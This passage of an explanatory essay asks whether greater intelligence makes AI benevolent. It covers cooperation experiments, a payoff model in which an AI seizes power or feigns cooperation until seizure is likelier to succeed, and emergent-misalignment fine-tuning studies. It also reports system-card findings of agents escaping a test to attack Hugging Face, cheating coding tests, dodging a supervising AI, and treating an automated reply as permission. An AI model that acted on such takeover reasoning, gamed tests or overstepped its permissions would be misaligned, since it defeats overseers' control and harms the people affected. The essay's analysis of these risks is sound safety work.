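Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested whether more intelligent people cooperate more in games like this. Across all their experiments, 792 students took part, according to a working-paper version. The students took tests that included a measure of intelligence, and came back two days later to play for money. In the main experiments, the researchers put the higher scorers in one group and the lower scorers in another without telling them why. Each student played many repeated games, each against a new anonymous partner from the same group.

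In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 48 points each and two defectors got 25 each. A player who defected against a cooperator got 50, and the cooperator got 12. After every round, there was a 75% chance of another one with the same partner.

The two groups cooperated about equally often in the first five games. After that, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the more intelligent group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

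Proto and colleagues think the main reason is that less intelligent players made more mistakes in carrying out their strategies. They were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points immediately but lost them many more later. In a game where abandoning the cooperative pattern brought no immediate gain, both groups cooperated early and kept cooperating. The more intelligent players were no more forgiving and, if anything, were quicker to punish a partner who had defected.

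They also don't seem to have been kinder. When the researchers asked players why they had cooperated, the two groups were about equally likely to say that it was right or that it made them feel nice. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, increased cooperation only temporarily. The experiment supports the claim that intelligence improves conduct when cooperation pays, but it provides no evidence that intelligence changes what people ultimately care about.

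Even this benefit disappeared when the chance of another round fell to 50%. Apart from one unusual session, both groups then cooperated at similarly low rates. Yet the formula above gives a threshold of only (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08 for these payoffs, so cooperation could have been stable and left everyone better off. It probably failed because cooperating first is risky, and a shorter game leaves less time to recover the loss if the partner defects.

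The students were also playing against people of roughly their own ability, whereas a superintelligence would be much more capable than the people it dealt with. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how they and their partners had scored on an intelligence test. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because players with higher scores had less trust in partners with lower scores. In another game, where the players gained by coordinating but preferred different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they liked best. The players differed only slightly in intelligence, by comparison with a superintelligence. Their distrust may have been reasonable if less intelligent partners really did make more mistakes, but a superintelligence could distrust people for the same reason.

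### When one player can take everything

In all these games, the weaker player can still punish the stronger one by defecting. If one player instead becomes strong enough to seize everything, it receives 6 in every round from then on, its own 3 plus the 3 the other player used to get. Seizing is worth 6/(1 − *w*) and cooperating is worth 3/(1 − *w*), so seizing is better for every value of *w*. If *w* is 0.9, the totals are 60 and 30.

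In the ordinary game, a patient player cooperates because it would lose so much in later rounds by defecting. After a successful seizure, nobody is left who can punish the stronger player, so its patience no longer protects the weaker one.

The attempt might fail, of course. If it succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise yields nothing, in that round or later, a risk-neutral agent (one that cares only about the average payoff) will try it when

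*p* × 6/(1 − *w*) > 3/(1 − *w*)

which means when *p* is greater than 0.5. The weight on the future cancels out.

The threshold depends on how much the stronger player gains by force. If people work badly when forced and the seizure would bring in only 4 a round, *p* has to be above 0.75. If it would bring in 3 or less, the agent should never try. The claim that cooperation pays is strongest when force gains so little. That is realistic for a machine that needs people to run its power stations and make its chips, but less so once machines can do that work themselves.

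Whether cooperation pays also depends on the agent's goal. A machine that wants a million paperclips and can already buy nearly all of them would gain little by seizing the rest of the world. If it values a successful seizure at 10, continued cooperation at 9 and a failed attempt at 0, it will try only if its chance of success is above 90%. A machine that always wants more paperclips lacks this reason to keep cooperating.

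A patient agent may also cooperate because it is waiting for a better opportunity. Suppose that *w* is 0.9 and an attempt to take everything has a 60% chance of success now but will have a 95% chance in ten rounds. Trying now is worth 0.6 × 60 = 36. Cooperating for ten rounds and then trying is worth about 19.5 + 19.9 = 39.4, so the agent does best by waiting. During those ten rounds, it would behave exactly like an agent that meant to cooperate forever.

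Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, discuss several ways intelligence might make an agent behave better, including this kind of self-interest. They consider them insufficient or unlikely to work for highly intelligent AI without deliberate design. Waser reports that they replied to his argument about the villagers by asking what happens if the AI is so powerful that people can't threaten it. Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, summarizes a talk in which Fox made the similar point that this kind of good behavior depends on other people's ability to monitor, punish and reward, and that we may be unable to do any of these to a superintelligence. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, had already warned that intelligent machines would threaten the social contract by ending the roughly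 equal distribution of intelligence among members of society.

Waser answers that a group of diverse minds will always outperform a single immense one, so even an agent that nobody can threaten will eventually benefit from being sociable. But a machine that wanted diverse colleagues could build them, and might find them more useful than humans. The agent might also become sociable too late for us. Waser concedes that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath "for long enough to be a problem".

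He also says that people's moral sense, rather than their rationality, holds them in check. He therefore wants designers to give machines moral emotions that calculation can't override, and to make sure that no machine wants to have no equals. These are sensible proposals, but they rely on motives that designers put into the machine. Designers wouldn't need to do this if clever agents reliably cooperated out of self-interest.

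### Whether machines would seek power by default

The argument that self-interest won't keep a superintelligence friendly requires two premises besides the orthogonality thesis. One is that power would be useful to the machine whatever it wanted. The other is that the machine could get enough power to stop depending on us.

The first premise is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that some things help an agent achieve almost any final goal. Omohundro argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that an agent can usually do better with more of them. This is why, without special precautions, the chess-playing robot in his 2008 paper would acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. Cooperation can also be useful for almost any goal, but Armstrong specifies cooperation with other agents "of similar ability".

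Some philosophers doubt that power belongs on the list. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney describes two sets of objections from 2024. Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't think power is one of them. He points out that if "power" just means being able to achieve your ends without giving anything up, everyone has a reason to want it, but this is uninteresting. Thorstad examined several mathematical theorems about power-seeking and argued that they don't strongly support fears of catastrophe. According to Tarsney, both mainly show that the argument that agents will seek power is incomplete, not that agents won't seek it.

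Tarsney tries to repair the case. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes, and considers an agent that maximizes its expected utility and whose goals we know nothing about. If one option lets the agent do everything another would and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the option extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

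Real options are rarely so easy to compare, because each usually closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof uses an example that is easy to follow with four possible outcomes. The agent can have either of two powers:

- **Veto:** it rules out one outcome, and each of the other three has a 1/3 chance.
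- **Boost:** it raises the chance of one outcome to 1/2, and each of the other three has a 1/6 chance.

An agent that hates one outcome and is indifferent between the others prefers the veto, which rules that outcome out. The boost would leave a 1/6 chance of it. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent between the others prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success, compared with 1/3 under the veto. We can't say which power an agent will want unless we know something about its goals.

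This limits what instrumental convergence can predict about everyday choices, but it gives less reassurance that agents won't attempt a takeover. For every agent of this kind, absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is at least as good as any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that most such agents would find such power tempting unless they could expect to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it. The agent in the seizure game holds back under the same conditions.

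Tarsney thinks the convergence argument may be of little use for predicting what AI will do if no agent can hope for anything close to absolute power, as in the human world today. The claim that cooperation pays is strongest in such a world, because every agent has others to fear and to trade with. But a balance among powerful machines would not necessarily protect people. The machines could keep their agreements with one another while dividing up what used to belong to people, since only other machines could punish them.

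A machine can gain power without our losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings, but who would each defer if another asked for a different one. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it. A machine that wants to turn hospitals into paperclips is in this position.

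Tarsney doesn't claim that real machines' goals will be anything like random. Arguments from counting possible goals also face the problem that real goals may not resemble random ones. He allows that future AI agents might have values that give them no interest in power, or values close enough to ours that they would use it harmlessly. If so, people could be safe even after cooperation no longer benefited the agents.

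## The claim that AI trained on human writing takes on human values

Tarsney allowed that future AI agents might have values close enough to ours that they would use power harmlessly. One reason to expect this is that companies train their most capable systems on human writing. A system that has learned from what people wrote about promises, nursing, apologies and revenge might come to care about some of the things those people cared about. It would then treat people well even when nobody could punish it for treating them badly.

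The claim is only about AI trained on human writing, so someone who believes it can accept that an intelligent paperclip maker is possible and still think that companies aren't building one.

### How companies make a language model

A large language model is a program that reads some text and gives a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Companies make one in roughly four stages:

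1. They have a neural network predict a vast amount of human writing, piece by piece. If the network gave the correct next word a probability of *p*, its error is −log₂ *p*, which is 1 bit if *p* was 1/2 and 3 bits if *p* was 1/8. Software then adjusts the numbers inside the network to make the error smaller. This stage is pre-training, and it produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly.
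2. They train the base model on sample conversations in which an assistant answers requests.
3. People compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one. A second network learns to predict their choices, and engineers adjust the model so that its answers score higher. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback.
4. They set the model tasks, such as repairing a program, and reward it when its work passes an automatic check.

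Post-training is all training after the first stage. Fine-tuning is training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples.

Values could enter at any stage of training, and they may differ between stages. Pre-training rewards accurate prediction, whether the person speaking is kind or cruel. If a novel reads "The torturer looked at the boy and", a model that expects an act of kindness will usually make a large error. The human comparisons introduce the preferences of the people who make them and of the company that instructs those people. IEAI (2026) distinguishes preferences from instructions, interests and values, and a person can prefer a flattering answer to an honest one. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) criticizes the field for often using "value" as a "weasel word" for narrow goals about providing a service. The automatic checks in the last stage may have nothing to do with how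 people ought to be treated, because a program is accepted if it passes the tests.

### Knowing, acting and caring

"The model takes on human values" can mean that it *knows* them, so it can tell what people will call cruel or unfair. It can also mean that the model can *play* a character who holds them. Or it can mean that the model *holds* them and acts on them even under pressure to do something else.

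A model trained on human writing can learn how people with human values behave without holding those values itself, just as an actor can play a devoted nurse without sharing the nurse's concern for others. If the theatre catches fire, we may find out whether the actor would rescue anyone. The model would be benevolent only if it held human values, including concern for others.

Few people now doubt that language models have learned a great deal about human values. The forum post *Alignment is proven tractable* argues that older work on AI risk relied on the premise that nobody could convey their values to a computer, and that language models have made this premise false. It adds that the problem is now tractable but not solved. Another post, *Alignment is not that hard*, gives the standard reply to people reassured by this knowledge: "The issue is whether it cares."

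It is harder to distinguish playing a character with certain values from holding those values in a language model than in an actor, who has a life outside the role. If a model played a kind assistant in every situation, including those where kindness put it at a disadvantage, it's not obvious what more it would have to do to count as holding that value. The practical question for safety is how stable the character is.

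### The thesis allows inheritance

Bostrom wrote in 2012 that a digital copy of a human brain may inherit that person's motives, and that some of these might survive upgrades that made the copy superintelligent. He warned that making the copy, or later running and upgrading it, could easily corrupt them.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't rule out this kind of inheritance, because a kind superintelligence is one of the points on Bostrom's graph.

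A language model copies a human mind much less closely than an emulation does, because it learns from what millions of people wrote rather than from the mechanisms in any one person's brain. Different mechanisms can produce similar writing. His warning about corruption also applies to language models, since post-training is a deliberate attempt to change how a model behaves.

Language models have also made it less clear that, as Bostrom thought in 2012, giving a machine a simple goal is easier than giving it human values. A base model contains a detailed picture of human values before anyone gives it a goal, so engineers do not have to write those values down from scratch, though they still have to make the model act on them.

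### The case for alignment by default

To align an AI is, roughly, to make it pursue what its developers or users intend. People who believe in "alignment by default" think that ordinary training on human data already does much of this work. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, which appeared in spring 2026, is among the best statements of the view. It argues roughly as follows:

1. Human writing is full of norms. A promise binds the speaker, an accusation calls for an answer, and an excuse admits that there was a standard to meet.
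2. A model can't learn what words mean without learning how people use them, so it learns these norms as it learns the language.
3. Pre-training therefore leaves the model with a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and what they count as reasonable.
4. Post-training selects from the behavior that pre-training has already made available, and doesn't have to create good behavior from nothing.
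5. We should therefore expect models made in this way to be at least partly aligned.

Cosmos Institute accepts that the orthogonality thesis is correct in the abstract but calls it misleading about the systems companies build. That position is consistent, but the institute's attempt to test the thesis is less convincing. It argues that if orthogonality applied directly to language models in a strong sense, we should have seen more clear cases of catastrophic misalignment. But the thesis doesn't imply anything about how often a particular kind of training goes wrong. The lack of a catastrophe is evidence only against the views of people who expected one by now, and it is weak evidence because an AI may have had no opportunity to cause one.

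The argument depends heavily on its second step. Mastering the word "promise" plausibly requires understanding that promises bind, but a swindler understands this too and uses it to deceive people. The essay suggests that a system whose skill consists in using norms may be unable to be indifferent to them. However, the writing it learned from includes the words of swindlers, and predicting those words well takes the same skill.

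The fourth step has better support. Cosmos Institute describes a study from March 2026 that compared how well base models and their post-trained versions predicted thousands of human decisions in strategic games. In games with several rounds, where players could reward and retaliate, the base models predicted better by nearly ten to one. In games with one round, the post-trained models did better. These results fit the idea that pre-training captures a wide range of human conduct and post-training narrows it, but they don't show whether the conduct that remains is kind.

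The essay describes two results that would prove the claim wrong. The first is that changing how a prompt is framed makes base models no more likely to behave like humans. The second is that engineers align an agent that has never received human data as easily as they align a language model. Base models would pass the first test merely by continuing sad stories sadly. The second fairly tests whether human text helps with alignment, but it couldn't distinguish a model that holds human values from one that imitates them well.

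*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, a forum post from late 2025, argues from how models behave. Its author finds them "really nice and somewhat naive", and says it is very hard to make them dishonest or evil just by prompting. In one example, a model under pressure at a simulated trading firm makes an illegal insider trade. The rate fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged misbehavior and rose to nearly 100% when they encouraged it. The author concludes that the model was trying to do what it thought people wanted.

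That reading is reasonable, but the behavior is evidence of obedience. A trader who cared about the people on the other side of illegal deals would not agree nearly every time the boss encouraged one.

Commenters disputed even the claim that models are obedient. One had asked a model for quotations from a long PDF and received invented ones, even after insisting on real ones. Others thought this was an error rather than a lie, since a system that can't read a file may produce what the file would probably contain. Another commenter gave a better example from Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time, even when the prompt asked it to say that a task was impossible and not to write code that merely fitted the tests.

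### How exact the values have to be

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that present methods would give a superintelligence values very unlike ours. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, summarises their reasoning. Training rewards behavior, so it produces whatever strange drives happen to lead to that behavior. In a more powerful system, or in situations unlike those in training, the same drives lead to disaster.

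Critics of the claim compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for spreading their genes but gave them desires for things like sugar and sex. People can now satisfy those desires without the calories or the children, by using artificial sweeteners and contraception. But our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have turned into a desire, whereas a language model has learned about honesty and harm before anyone starts to reward its behavior. This difference makes it more plausible that AI could take on human values.

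In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time is not therefore "95 percent nice". They also argue that nearly perfect values might not be enough, because a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty could fill the future with repetitions of the same excellent day. They don't expect this outcome, but use it to show how much could be lost if an AI lacked a single human value.

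Carlsmith agrees that alien motives would be a serious problem in an AI that pushed the whole future towards its own long-term goals, but he replies that we don't need to build that kind of AI. We could aim for one that follows instructions safely, and then the most important motives are those that make it reject opportunities to go rogue. An AI bookkeeper's indifference to novelty does no harm if it also refuses to steal. Its reasons for refusing don't have to be human, as long as it refuses in every dangerous situation it actually meets. He compares this to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

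The two sides are partly describing different AI systems, and each is persuasive about the systems it describes. Carlsmith mainly defends AI of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help people make its successors safe. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AI with strange drives to turn down power. He also admits that an AI with some long-term goal might find a harmful plan that its scruples don't rule out, and that strange motives make its behavior in new situations harder to predict. In an earlier essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he explains that a direct test can't remove this doubt, because testing whether an AI would refuse a real chance to take over would require giving it that chance.

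His argument makes inherited benevolence less necessary without making it more likely. The bookkeeper could refuse to rob the bank without caring about its customers. But the argument still depends on good behavior carrying over from familiar situations to unfamiliar ones, and a series of experiments has shown that bad behavior can carry over surprisingly far.

### From bad code to bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), they used 6,000 examples, each pairing a request such as "Write a function that copies a file" with a reply that contained a security flaw. The replies did not warn the user about the flaw. Scimex's *AIs behaving badly* reports that the resulting model wrote insecure code about 80% of the time.

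The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that about 20% of the time, the retrained model also gave malicious answers to neutral, open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code. The original GPT-4o never did. The retrained model proposed that AI should enslave humans and recommended violence as a way to make quick money. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. It was small when the model was trained on only 500 different examples.

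In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI repeated and extended the experiment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question, they generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly malicious, and the subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not make it malicious. A reasoning model also became broadly malicious when they rewarded it for wrong answers instead of showing it examples. Its written reasoning sometimes included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona.

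Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the effect in four smaller models that anyone can download. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers in one subject, then asked it eight unrelated questions, 30 times each. The table shows the percentage of answers that a grading model judged both coherent and misaligned.

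| Model | Harmful medical advice | Harmful legal advice | Harmful security advice | Good advice (highest of the three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9 | 23.8 | 27.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7 | 21.3 | 26.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5 | 16.7 | 18.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 0.0 |

The last column shows the control models, which learned from good answers in the same subjects. A rate of 0.4% is one bad answer in 240.

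The effect is not equally strong everywhere. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data, and measured each change as a share of the room there was for things to get worse:

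shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that deceived people in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and 71% after would have a shift of 0.42. Averaged over all the behaviors and datasets, the shifts ranged from 0.565 for the most susceptible model to 0.001 for the least, with controls near zero. The fine-tuning method reached fewer parts of the most resistant model, so its small shift may not mean that it had a firmer character. Averaged over these models, the insecure-code dataset increased discrimination but produced no misalignment on the eight questions that most researchers use, so a researcher who asked only those questions would have missed the change.

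These results also test Railton's hypothesis that an AI that lost its ethical responsiveness would lose general intelligence too. Llama 3.3 70B had the second-largest shift, 0.306, but its scores on three ability tests fell by only 1.7 percentage points on average. Qwen3-8B had a shift of 0.236, and its scores improved by one point. Both models also gave more incoherent answers, but their abilities did not collapse. Railton could still be right that a model has to absorb human norms while it is learning to think, since all of these models had done so before anyone corrupted them.

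### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pre-training text. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down suppressed the malice in the fine-tuned models.

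They therefore suggest that the model learns many characters in pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad code strengthens a character who would write such code, along with that character's other habits. As a rough example, suppose a model starts with odds of 99:1 that an assistant is helpful rather than malicious, and a malicious assistant is 20 times more likely than a helpful one to hide a flaw in a program. One flawed program shifts the odds to 99:20, and a second shifts them to 99:400, which favours malice. A real network adjusts its weights rather than calculating odds, but the example shows how programs that never mention slavery could favour a character who approves of it. The explanation doesn't show why the models don't just become careless, since a careless programmer would also write flawed code.

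Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. Turning up one of them in Gemma 3 produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, far more often than fine-tuning had. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, deny that fine-tuning switches the model to a generally evil character. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how close each of 822 test questions was to the fine-tuning data. Closer questions tended to get more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Rewriting the training material from advice into code, or from code into advice, reduced the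 misalignment by about half. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also report that a model's internal state before fine-tuning helps predict which questions it will later answer badly.

The two accounts may both be partly right, since a question could bring out a character more strongly when it resembles the text that first evoked the character. But when Li and colleagues added a few random word fragments to the end of a question, which left its meaning unchanged, the score for evil had an average spread of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. This is hard to fit to any human character, because a cruel person doesn't turn kind when someone adds meaningless sounds to the end of a sentence. The model's evil answers come from human writing, but whatever determines when it gives them looks more like the strange tangle that worries Yudkowsky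 and Soares.

### Which character is the default

These results don't show that a model trained on human writing is malicious by default. The original GPT-4o gave no malicious answers, the controls gave almost none, and the researchers had to supply deliberately bad data. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, 25% bad health advice was enough to cause mild misalignment, while bad code had to make up 75% of the data to do the same. The effect was easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code cut the malicious model's rate to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice cut it to 0.5%.

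But these were finished products, which companies had trained to behave well. Base models are a better guide to what human writing does by itself, and Cosmos Institute concedes that they produce toxic text in character and that nobody would call them ready for use. An intermediate case is a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues gave it a misalignment score of 7% for a few specific failings, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users, but found no general malice. This is some evidence that decent behavior doesn't come only from safety training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of human writing, because OpenAI had still rewarded this version for answering people's requests.

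### Objections to the inheritance

Fine-tuning GPT-4o has shown directly that a model can know human values without holding them. After training on 6,000 programs with security flaws, it recommended enslaving people, and training on 120 secure programs restored its good behavior. Neither set of programs taught it anything about what people think of slavery, so its knowledge of human values stayed roughly the same while its behavior changed twice. Some models may still hold human values, but we can't infer that a model does from the fact that it learned from human text.

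Cosmos Institute considers a similar objection, that an actor who can play both a saint and a villain is not necessarily a saint. It replies that post-training works because the model has learned the whole range of human conduct. That is probably true, but then the model is good because competent people selected good conduct from that range. Bostrom treated this separately from inheritance, as predicting a machine's goals from the competence of its designers.

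Another objection is that human writing contains cruelty as well as kindness. Vetter and colleagues confirmed this when they traced the villains to the web, but their next experiment makes the objection less alarming. Fine-tuning models on the villainous documents themselves did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Training on documents about villains seems much less harmful to a model than training on examples of an assistant behaving like one, although the machine-written phrasing could also explain the difference.

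Ordinary human weakness may be a bigger problem than villainy. A Cosmos Institute essay describes work in which Anthropic found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions and traced them largely to pre-training. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to use blackmail in a test. The essay concludes that models "inherit all of us", and that the remedies for a model that cuts corners are the ones that work on people, such as clearer instructions and better review. Those remedies require a supervisor who can check the work. People have also acquired their values among others of roughly equal power, so even a faithful copy of an average person's values would be a poor guarantee of good behavior in a machine that nobody could restrain.

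The best-supported objection is that later training can override whatever a model inherited. The bad data in most of these experiments was artificial, but rewards for passing tests are an ordinary part of training a model, and they can teach it to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that a model could pass by, for example, quitting before the tests ran. The models had first been trained on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as compatible with good character, but the cheating still spread into wider misalignment. Wang and colleagues got a milder result on real coding problems, where models that had learned to cheat showed no broad malice but deceived people more and were more likely to sabotage oversight.

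A 2024 study, which Cosmos Institute cites, suggests that models tend to slip back towards their pre-trained behavior when later training stops reinforcing the new behavior. A defender of the claim could argue that what a model inherits from human writing is therefore its most durable part. But the model would be slipping back towards the base model, which can continue a story about a torturer as readily as one about a nurse.

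A company can also do harm before its tests show anything. Wang and colleagues found that when only 5% of the training examples were bad, the villain feature was already more active, but the rate of malicious answers in their tests was still 0%. And if a model is available to download, anyone with a few thousand bad examples can give it a bad character in an afternoon, whatever its makers intended and however much kind human writing it was trained on.

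## The claim that AI models behave better as they grow more capable

Companies test their models before releasing them, and outsiders test many of them too, so we can check whether the more capable ones behave better. If they do, the tendency claim would have support from machines as well as from the clever people we know. The orthogonality thesis doesn't predict the result, since it is consistent with any trend among existing models.

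In some tests, a model answers questions about what somebody ought to do. In others, it carries out a task while researchers record whether it cheats, lies or breaks into systems. A model could do well on the first kind and badly on the second, like Dung's hypothetical superintelligence, which says killing is wrong and then kills everyone.

### Which pedestrian to spare

The best evidence for the claim comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people made 40 million choices about a self-driving car that can't avoid an accident. For example, the car might have to hit either a young man crossing legally or two elderly women crossing on red. Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, put such dilemmas to 52 language models, most of them 10,000 or 50,000 times.

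They measured how much each of nine features changed the chance that the car would spare someone. People scored about 0.6 for species, which means that being human rather than a pet raised the chance by about 60 percentage points. Ahmad and Takemoto then compared each model's nine scores (*m*) with the human ones (*h*):

distance = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + ... + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²]

A model that matched people on seven features but scored 0.9 on the other two, where people score 0.6, would have a distance of about 0.42.

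Among models whose developers publish the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), larger ones tended to be closer to people. The rank correlation between size and distance was −0.54, where −1 would mean every larger model was closer than every smaller one. Parameter count is only a rough guide to capability. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, while most smaller Llamas were between 1.1 and 1.6.

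There were many exceptions. When Meta updated its 8-billion-parameter Llama from version 3 to 3.1, the distance rose from 0.8 to 1.6. The distance for Google's smallest Gemma model rose from 1.1 to 2.0 over two updates. Claude 3 Opus, the most capable model in its family, was further from people than Claude 3 Haiku, the least capable.

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) extended the work to 75 model versions with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. The correlation was stronger, at −0.73, and the distance fell roughly in proportion to size^−0.10. A model ten times larger was therefore about 21% closer to people. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger (2^10 = 1,024).

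Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, and the difference was greater for small models. In Takemoto's fitted equation, such reasoning reduces the distance by about 30% in a model with 1 billion parameters but by about 9% in one with 100 billion. This is better evidence for the tendency claim than the result about size, because reasoning is closer than size to what we mean by intelligence.

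However, a model can be closer to people without being morally better. Participants in the Moral Machine preferred to save fit people over fat ones (a score of 0.2) and high-status people over low-status ones (0.3). A model that agreed with them about everything else but gave no weight to fitness or status would have a distance of √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36, and would count as worse than a model that shared both prejudices. GPT-4, which came closest to people overall, slightly preferred to save fat people over fit ones.

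On other moral questions, more capable models seem to agree less with people. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared how 21 models and a representative sample of Americans rated the wrongness of 116 acts, from 0 to 4. The acts included a boy chuckling at an amputee on the subway and an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. Models generally ranked the kinds of wrongdoing much as people did. But for almost every AI company, the larger and more capable models' ratings were further from the human ones, because they gave less weight to loyalty and authority and more to harm, fairness and liberty.

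Kirgis calls these results preliminary. He saw the trend in a plot that reduces each model's answers to two dimensions, and he had few models from any one company. If the trend is real, it fits the tendency claim rather well, since concern about harm is closer to benevolence than loyalty to an employer is. Many people would call it an improvement, but others would call it a political bias. We can't use the human average to decide who is right, or whether Takemoto's larger models are better.

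In any case, these models gave up nothing by answering. A paperclip maker could give the same answers if it knew what people thought.

### Models that get stuck

A model's conduct is easiest to judge when it can't finish its task honestly. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

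According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, the incident centered on difficult puzzles from a hacking benchmark. The agents may have broken into Hugging Face because they couldn't solve the puzzles honestly. If so, they didn't need to dislike the company, just as the strong planner doesn't need to dislike people to choose the plan that helps nobody. A less capable model with the same aim would probably have failed the test and harmed no one.

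OpenAI then built a new test for this kind of failure. It took some of the hardest puzzles from the same benchmark, in which the solver has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and hid a second copy of the text in the software that ran the test, where models were not supposed to look. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older and weaker model, attacked that software in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned puzzle legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

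The first six rows below come from OpenAI's system card, and the last comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, ran the test in the sixth row.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the software running the test | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a supervising AI that had refused its request | 5% | 0% |
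| Looked for a way past a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Did something unintended in office work, such as making an unauthorized payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research job | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed an attack on outside software during a hacking test | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra was also more honest about its work than Sol. In coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol made misleading claims four times as often as Astra. When its search tool was broken, Sol failed to report this ten times as often.

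The first six rows of the table are good evidence that the more capable model behaves better, but the last test is evidence against it. In that test, AISI gave each model a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so nothing real was at risk, and OpenAI's filters against hacking were off. Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, in which it invented identities to deceive developers, won their trust with useful contributions, and then slipped harmful code into software that other people relied on. GPT-5.5, which is older than Sol, never completed such an attack.

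Astra was also the only one of the three models to ask for permission. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

Astra attacked far less often when its instructions were clearer. According to the system card, in one version of the test it attacked in 60 of 499 runs when nobody had mentioned the internet, but in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI describes a similar habit in its coding models, which assume that "actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited".

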